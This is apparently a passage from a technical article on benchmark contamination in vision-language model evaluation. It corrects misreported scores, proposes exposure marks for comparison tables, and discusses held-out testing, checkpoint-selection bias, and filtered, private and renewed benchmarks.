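| IDEFICS-80B's score of 45.2 | OK-VQA (Hugging Face), GQA (Liu and colleagues) |
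| Best specialist on GQA, 72.1 | CFR (Bai and colleagues), PaLI-X (Liu and colleagues) |

The reported GQA scores for BLIP-2 differ enough to change a conclusion. InstructBLIP, with the same language model, scored 49.5, which is 8.5 points above the BLIP-2 score that Dai and colleagues report (41.0) and 17.2 above the one that Bai and colleagues report (32.3). Dai and colleagues trained this version of BLIP-2 themselves, so their score is the better one to use. Zhao and colleagues give the same number, 41.0, for VQAv2, possibly because the GQA score was entered in the wrong column.

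The IDEFICS error is easier to establish. Neither *OBELICS* nor the model card reports a GQA score, and both give 45.2 for OK-VQA. Liu and colleagues also list the 9-billion-parameter model's OK-VQA score, 38.4, under GQA, and Zhao and colleagues repeat it. A reader of either table would think IDEFICS had been evaluated on GQA.

Anyone compiling a comparison table should copy each score from the paper that first reported it, along with the exact checkpoint, split and prompt. If that paper has no mark for exposure, they should check the training data and add one.

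### A corrected table

The table below reworks part of LLaVA-1.5's comparison. It uses letters instead of asterisks, so that exposure to questions and exposure to images have different marks:

- Q means that the model trained on the benchmark's questions and answers, together with their images.
- I means that it trained on images from the benchmark's source, but not on the benchmark's questions.
- I? means that it probably belongs under I, but someone still needs to compare the image IDs.
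- No letter means that the developers list neither kind of training.

| Model | VQAv2 | GQA | VizWiz | TextVQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDEFICS-80B | 60.0 (I) | no score | 36.0 | 30.9 |
| BLIP-2, FlanT5-XXL | 65.0 (I) | 44.6 (I) | 29.4 | 44.1 |
| InstructBLIP, Vicuna-7B | no score (Q) | 49.2 (I) | 34.5 | 50.1 (I?) |
| Qwen-VL | 79.5 (Q) | 59.3 (Q) | 35.2 | 63.8 (Q) |
| LLaVA-1.5, 7 billion parameters | 78.5 (Q) | 62.0 (Q) | 50.0 | 58.2 (I?) |

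The table now gives Qwen-VL's VQAv2 score as 79.5, the figure its developers report. BLIP-2's row uses the FlanT5-XXL version throughout because that version scored 65.0. The table has no bold type or overall average, and readers should rank scores only against others with the same letter.

The letters alone don't identify the split or the training stage, so the table also needs a footnote. The same format works for newer benchmarks. For example, the AI2D scores of LLaVA-OneVision-1.5, from 2025, would need a Q and the note "split unknown". For the table above, the footnote could read:

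Qwen-VL trained on images and annotations from VQAv2, GQA and TextVQA in its second pretraining stage, but the splits are not stated. For VQAv2, LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP used images and annotations from the training split in instruction tuning, while IDEFICS-80B and BLIP-2 were pretrained on COCO images with captions, split not stated. For GQA, LLaVA-1.5 used images and annotations from the training split in instruction tuning, while BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP were pretrained on Visual Genome images with captions, split not stated. For TextVQA, InstructBLIP and LLaVA-1.5 used TextCaps images and captions in instruction tuning; InstructBLIP used the training split, and the split for LLaVA-1.5 is not stated. The prompts for IDEFICS-80B also included two examples from the benchmark with the images removed.

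## Setting benchmarks aside for a zero-shot test

A table can mark the scores of models that trained on a benchmark's data, but only a model's developers can arrange a zero-shot test. They have to choose the benchmark before training and keep its questions out of the data at every stage. If they choose it later, they have to retrain the model without those questions.

Developers can hold out a dataset to measure how well a model handles new questions of a familiar kind, or hold out a task to measure how well it handles a new kind of question. The right test depends on what they want to find out. InstructBLIP's developers planned for both kinds of test.

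### How InstructBLIP's developers divided their data

Dai and colleagues sorted 26 datasets into 11 task groups, trained on 13 and held out the other 13. They withheld four groups entirely, and chose the datasets so that no evaluation data would appear in the training sets.

| Task group | Held in | Held out |
|---|---|---|
| Captions | COCO captions, web captions | NoCaps, Flickr30K |
| Captions that require reading | TextCaps | none |
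| Questions about images | VQAv2 | VizWiz |
| Questions that need outside knowledge | OK-VQA, A-OKVQA | ScienceQA |
| Questions that require reading | OCR-VQA | TextVQA |
| Writing questions | adapted from question-answering datasets | none |
| LLaVA's synthetic data | LLaVA-Instruct-150K | none |
| Visual reasoning | none | GQA, VSR, IconQA |
| Questions about videos | none | MSVD-QA, MSRVTT-QA, iVQA |
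| Conversation about an image | none | Visual Dialog |
| Image classification | none | Hateful Memes |

The 13 held-in datasets are less varied than one might expect from their number. An appendix describes only eight, so the question-writing versions and the parts of LLaVA's data are probably counted separately.

How new a withheld task is depends on how the developers group the datasets. GQA belongs to a withheld group, visual reasoning, but its questions are short and about everyday photographs, much like those in VQAv2. A strict reader would call GQA a held-out dataset but not a held-out task. The video questions are also less new than they seem, because the model receives four still frames from each video and a short question.

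The results fit this reading. With the language model FlanT5-XXL, InstructBLIP averaged 4.5 points more than BLIP-2 on the eight datasets from withheld groups. The average gain was 8.7 points on the three video datasets but only 2.0 on the other five. On VSR, where the model judges statements about how two objects are placed, InstructBLIP scored 65.6, below BLIP-2's 68.2. These averages mix several metrics, so they are only a rough guide.

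### What a held-in average would have hidden

Dai and colleagues also tested whether the instructions mattered or whether training on many datasets was enough. They trained the same BLIP-2 model, with the smaller FlanT5-XL, in three ways. The first version was trained with written instructions, such as a request for a short description. The second was trained with only the inputs and answers, and the third with a label before each input naming the task and dataset. The last two are forms of multitask training.

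All three versions did about equally well on the held-in datasets. On eight held-out datasets, the version with instructions was clearly better, while the multitask versions stayed close to the original BLIP-2. In the paper's main results, BLIP-2 averages 46.4 across those eight datasets and InstructBLIP averages 52.8.

A developer who looked only at the held-in average would have seen a tie. They might have chosen plain multitask training because it is simpler, without knowing that it had barely improved performance on unfamiliar datasets.

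The comparison somewhat disadvantaged the plain version, which received instructions at test time but had trained without them. This mismatch can't be the whole explanation, because Dai and colleagues tested the labelled version both with instructions and with its labels. For held-out datasets, though, the label could name only the task.

Another experiment by Dai and colleagues shows the same problem with a held-in average. When they stopped giving the question to the connector in the Vicuna-7B version, that average fell only from 100.8 to 98.9 (captioning scores can exceed 100), while the score on iVQA, a held-out video dataset, fell from 52.2 to 36.8.

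### Choosing a model by its benchmark score

A benchmark can shape a model even if none of its questions enter the training data. Developers often train several versions, score each one on a benchmark and keep the best, as Ok, Kang and Lee (2026) note in *Hierarchical Compression of Vision-Language Model Benchmarks*. The chosen version may suit that benchmark unusually well, or it may have scored highest by chance.

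In *Flamingo*, Alayrac, Donahue and colleagues (2022) set aside 11 of their 16 benchmarks, including VizWiz and TextVQA, and made no design decisions on them. During development, they compared designs on the other five, which were VQAv2, OK-VQA, COCO captions and two video datasets.

Alayrac and colleagues also split the data for each development benchmark, making decisions on one set of questions and reporting scores on another. This removes the effect of a lucky score on particular questions, but the design may still suit VQAv2 better than other datasets. They warn that their development scores "may be biased" for this reason.

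Flamingo's 56.3 on VQAv2 and 50.6 on OK-VQA are therefore zero-shot scores on benchmarks used during its development. Its 31.6 on VizWiz is better evidence of how it handles a new dataset. IDEFICS scored 4.4 points higher on VizWiz, but some of that lead may be due to Hugging Face choosing the IDEFICS checkpoint partly by its VizWiz validation score.

A simple calculation shows how much luck can add. Suppose a developer compares *k* equally good checkpoints whose scores vary by chance with standard deviation *σ*. The best score will be too high by about

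*c<sub>k</sub>* × *σ*,

where *c<sub>k</sub>* is the average maximum of *k* draws from a standard normal distribution. For 20 checkpoints, *c<sub>k</sub>* is about 1.87. SR's standard deviations for retrained copies of LLaVA-1.5 give a rough idea of *σ*. With 0.14, the larger of the two figures for VQAv2, the best of 20 would be about 0.3 points too high. With 1.38, the larger figure for VizWiz, it would be about 2.6 points too high. The calculation assumes that the checkpoints vary independently, whereas checkpoints from one run tend to resemble each other, so the real effect would usually be smaller.

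Twenty checkpoints is a realistic number. Dai and colleagues trained for up to 60,000 steps and checked performance every 3,000, then chose one checkpoint of each model for all the datasets. Using a single checkpoint is good practice because it stops developers from picking the best one for each benchmark. However, they don't say which data they used to choose the checkpoint. The held-out scores are unaffected if they used only held-in validation sets, but any held-out dataset they used was in effect a development benchmark.

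The same question applies to their design experiments, which report scores on five held-out datasets, including GQA and VizWiz. Reporting these scores is harmless if the design was already final, but using them to choose the design is a form of selection.

### Declaring the lists

Developers can make their choices easier to judge by publishing which benchmarks influenced the work. *20/20 Vision Language Models* does this for 20 benchmarks. DatologyAI trained two models with the same design, training recipe and amount of training, one on an existing collection and the other on DatologyAI's reworked version of it.

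The paper lists 11 benchmarks as in-distribution and nine as out-of-distribution. It uses "in-distribution" in an unusual sense, for benchmarks whose task formats DatologyAI considered when it generated synthetic data or chose the mixture. DatologyAI did not use the out-of-distribution benchmarks in those decisions, though some test similar abilities.

| Benchmarks | Original data | Reworked data | Gain |
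|---|---|---|---|
| 11 in-distribution | 55.1 | 70.5 | 15.4 |
| The same, without four grounding tests | 68.8 | 73.6 | 4.8 |
| 9 out-of-distribution | 52.2 | 59.4 | 7.2 |

The average gain over all 20 benchmarks was 11.7 points, but the 7.2-point gain is a better guide to what to expect on a new kind of test. The in-distribution gain depends heavily on four grounding tests, in which the model locates objects in a picture. Scores on these rose by about 34 points on average. Without them, the in-distribution gain is smaller than the out-of-distribution gain, so the benefit wasn't limited to the formats DatologyAI had targeted.

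DatologyAI sells data curation, so it has a commercial interest in large gains. The declared lists still make the result more useful, because readers can set the targeted benchmarks aside. But readers have to trust the company about which benchmarks influenced its decisions, and a replication by an independent team would be more convincing.

The lists also don't show which training splits the models used. The original collection combines many open instruction datasets, so both models may have trained on questions from benchmarks on either list. Some benchmarks need checking part by part because they combine smaller datasets. OCRBench, one of the nine, spans 29 of them, according to *A Reconstruction-Based Framework for Caption Evaluation Beyond Reference Captions* (2026).

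A developer planning a held-out test can avoid most of these doubts by taking the following steps:

1. Before training, write down the held-out datasets and tasks, and date the list.
2. Check the starting checkpoints and instruction collections for them. VQAv2 can't be held out for a model that starts from Qwen-VL, or for one that trains on the whole of FineVision.
3. Remove the training split and everything made from it, including reworded questions, and decontaminate the rest of the data.
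4. Use some of the held-out benchmarks for development and save the others for the final test.
5. Fix the prompt, the metric and the rule for choosing a checkpoint.
6. Run the final test once, and publish every score on the list.

The fourth step is easy to skip when there are few suitable benchmarks. A developer with only two should still save one for the zero-shot test, because one result that didn't influence the design is more useful than two that did.

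### Are VQAv2, OK-VQA and OCR-VQA still in use?

Researchers still report scores on all three benchmarks in 2026. *Bifocal* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses VQAv2 and OK-VQA to test ways of discarding part of the image input to reduce the computation a model needs. VQAv2 is also one of the 43 benchmarks that Ok and colleagues collected for a study of how to shorten evaluations. *A Reconstruction-Based Framework for Caption Evaluation Beyond Reference Captions* includes only a 5% sample of OCR-VQA.

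Exposure to benchmark training splits does little harm in a study like the one by Yin and colleagues. They compare LLaVA-1.5, one of their main test models, with versions of itself that receive less image input. Every version has the same exposure, so the comparison doesn't require zero-shot scores.

The results suggest that such benchmarks are no longer very demanding. Yin and colleagues call general visual question answering "a lenient test" because a model keeps most of its score even when they discard parts of the image at random. With a third of the image input, three published methods kept between 93.9% and 98.1% of LLaVA-1.5's general score but no more than 14.0% of its grounding score. The general score may hold up partly because LLaVA-1.5 knows the common answers.

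For new models, neither the 2025 comparison of LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 with Qwen2.5-VL nor the 20 benchmarks in *20/20 Vision Language Models* include any of the three datasets. Two papers aren't enough to show what the developers of every leading model report. Even so, the three datasets are poor choices for a new zero-shot test, because so many instruction collections include their training splits.

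### Filtered, private and renewed tests

Developers who want a better zero-shot test than an old public dataset have three main options. Each protects against a different problem, but none by itself rules out exposure to a training split.

| Kind of test | What it protects against | What can still go wrong | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered | Questions that a model can answer without the picture | Exposure to the original benchmarks | Checking every question |
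| Private answers | Training on the test answers | Training on a published training split | Running a server, with little outside checking |
| Renewed | Training on test questions before their release | Practice on similar older questions | Writing and checking new questions regularly |

MMStar is a well-known filtered test. Its developers were responding to results such as one described in *Dynamic Multimodal Evaluation with Flexible Complexity by Vision-Language Bootstrapping* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). Without the images, Sphinx-X-MoE scored 43.6% on MMMU, a benchmark covering many academic subjects. The language model it was built on scored much lower, which suggests that some questions had leaked into Sphinx-X-MoE's multimodal training data.

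Ok and colleagues apply a similar filter to their 43 benchmarks. They run several models without images and remove a question if at least two-thirds of the models answer it correctly. They also remove questions that all 30 of their test models get right with the image, since these can't distinguish between the models. Together the filters remove 30% of 386,324 questions. The second filter makes the test more efficient but has nothing to do with leakage, so the 30% is not a contamination rate.

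Removing the images doesn't catch every shortcut. In *ASTERISM*, Cho, Lee and colleagues (2026) examined 32,688 questions from 19 benchmarks that are supposed to require several images. They found that 21.2% of the questions could be answered from one image, and another 3.0% from the question alone. Removing all the images would have exposed only that 3.0%.

To find the rest, Cho and colleagues first filtered the questions with four open models. Two stronger models then examined each remaining question, and a person settled disagreements. Two human reviewers checked a sample of 1,000 questions and agreed with each other on only 82.3%, so even careful filtering involves judgement.

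A filtered test still consists of old questions. Filtering VQAv2 in this way would leave questions that come from the same annotators and have the same common answers as those LLaVA-1.5 was trained on.

VQAv2 keeps its test answers private, which makes them hard to train on, and limits submissions, which makes it harder to choose a model by its test score. Developers can still train on the published questions, however. For a zero-shot test, the organisers should publish a few examples of the format but no training split.

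Keeping the questions private as well would give more protection, but outsiders then couldn't check them for mistakes. That matters because Cho and colleagues found label or scoring errors in 2.1% of the public questions they examined, and another 6.0% were ambiguous or unanswerable. Keeping questions private is also harder with closed models, because the evaluator usually has to send them to the developer's servers.

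Zhang and colleagues, who developed LMMs-Eval, also built LiveBench, which takes new material from more than 60 news outlets and from forums such as Reddit. Language models write questions from screenshots and check them. The team collects about 500 questions a month, keeps 100 to 300 and removes unsuitable ones by hand. A model that finished training before the material was published can't have memorised the questions.

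The small number of questions makes close scores hard to separate. In September 2024, GPT-4o scored 92.0 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 90.3. Even with 300 questions, the margin of error on the difference between two such scores could be almost five points. GPT-4o was also the main judge of the answers, so another judge needs to confirm its first place.

Zhang and colleagues argue that no evaluation can combine wide coverage, low cost and no contamination. A newer project, *MMBench-Live* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), has at least made renewing a benchmark much cheaper. Its software searches for recent images, writes questions and checks the answers with other tools. The project generated 5,900 new questions modelled on MMBench, an older multiple-choice benchmark. Each update takes one to two hours and costs about $30.

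The savings come with some errors. In repeated checks of 10% samples, 96.06% of the answers were correct, so the full set may contain around 230 wrong ones. These errors matter little for a ten-point gap between two models, but much more for a one-point gap.

The software used to build a test may also favour some models. In the main version of MMBench-Live, Qwen2.5-VL came first with 83.10%, and Qwen3-VL scored 80.41%. When Liu, Zhao and colleagues instead used Qwen3 models to plan the questions and collect the images, Qwen3-VL rose to 82.45% and took first place, while the other five models fell by 2.2 to 3.1 points. This could be chance, since there was only one test set of each kind, but developers should avoid building a test with a model they will later evaluate on it.

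Renewal weakened one sign of memorisation. Liu, Zhao and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-VL's confidence on original and reworded questions, assuming that a model is more confident about wording it has memorised. The average difference was 0.0118 on MMBench and 0.0060 on the new set. The difference should be close to zero for questions absent from the training data, so what remains on the new set probably has another cause, such as awkward rewording.

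For comparisons between exposed and unexposed models, however, the main limitation is that each new version resembles the old test. Liu, Zhao and colleagues kept MMBench's tasks, answer format and typical images so that scores from different versions would be comparable. A model trained on similar questions therefore keeps its advantage on each new version.

Editing old questions has the same drawback, because the edited questions still resemble the originals. Yang and colleagues add or remove objects in benchmark pictures, reword the questions, and separately check that the answer still holds. These edits make memorised answers less useful and can make a test harder. But a test for a zero-shot comparison should come from a different source, with different annotators and preferably a different kind of picture.

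### Does withholding data make the product worse?

Developers need to leave a benchmark's training data out only until the zero-shot test is over, and can then train on it. This addresses the reasonable concern that users want the best model and don't benefit when good data are left out. Dai and colleagues first tested InstructBLIP on ScienceQA as a held-out dataset, where the FlanT5-XXL version scored 70.6. They then fine-tuned it on ScienceQA and reached 90.7, which gave them both a zero-shot score and a stronger model for science questions.

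Alayrac and colleagues did much the same with Flamingo, which they tested before fine-tuning it on VQAv2, VizWiz and other datasets. In each case the two scores belong to different checkpoints, so a developer who releases the fine-tuned model can't advertise it with the earlier zero-shot score. Developers also shouldn't keep adding data and repeating the held-out test until the result looks good, because that turns the test into a development benchmark.

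Even permanently withholding a benchmark's training data can have little effect on performance if the mixture already contains similar data. Judging by the MME scores in Liu and colleagues' ablation, leaving GQA out of LLaVA-1.5's training would have meant giving up little performance, but withholding VQAv2 from the first LLaVA, which had no comparable data, would have meant giving up a lot.

The objection is strongest for whole tasks. A company that sells a document reader can't leave reading out of its training, and a second full-sized model just for evaluation may be too expensive. It could test its training recipe on a smaller model trained without the task, or give up the zero-shot claim and report an exposed score. A company making an app for blind users has good reason to train on VizWiz. It could then test the app on new questions collected after training, from users who agree to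 share them.
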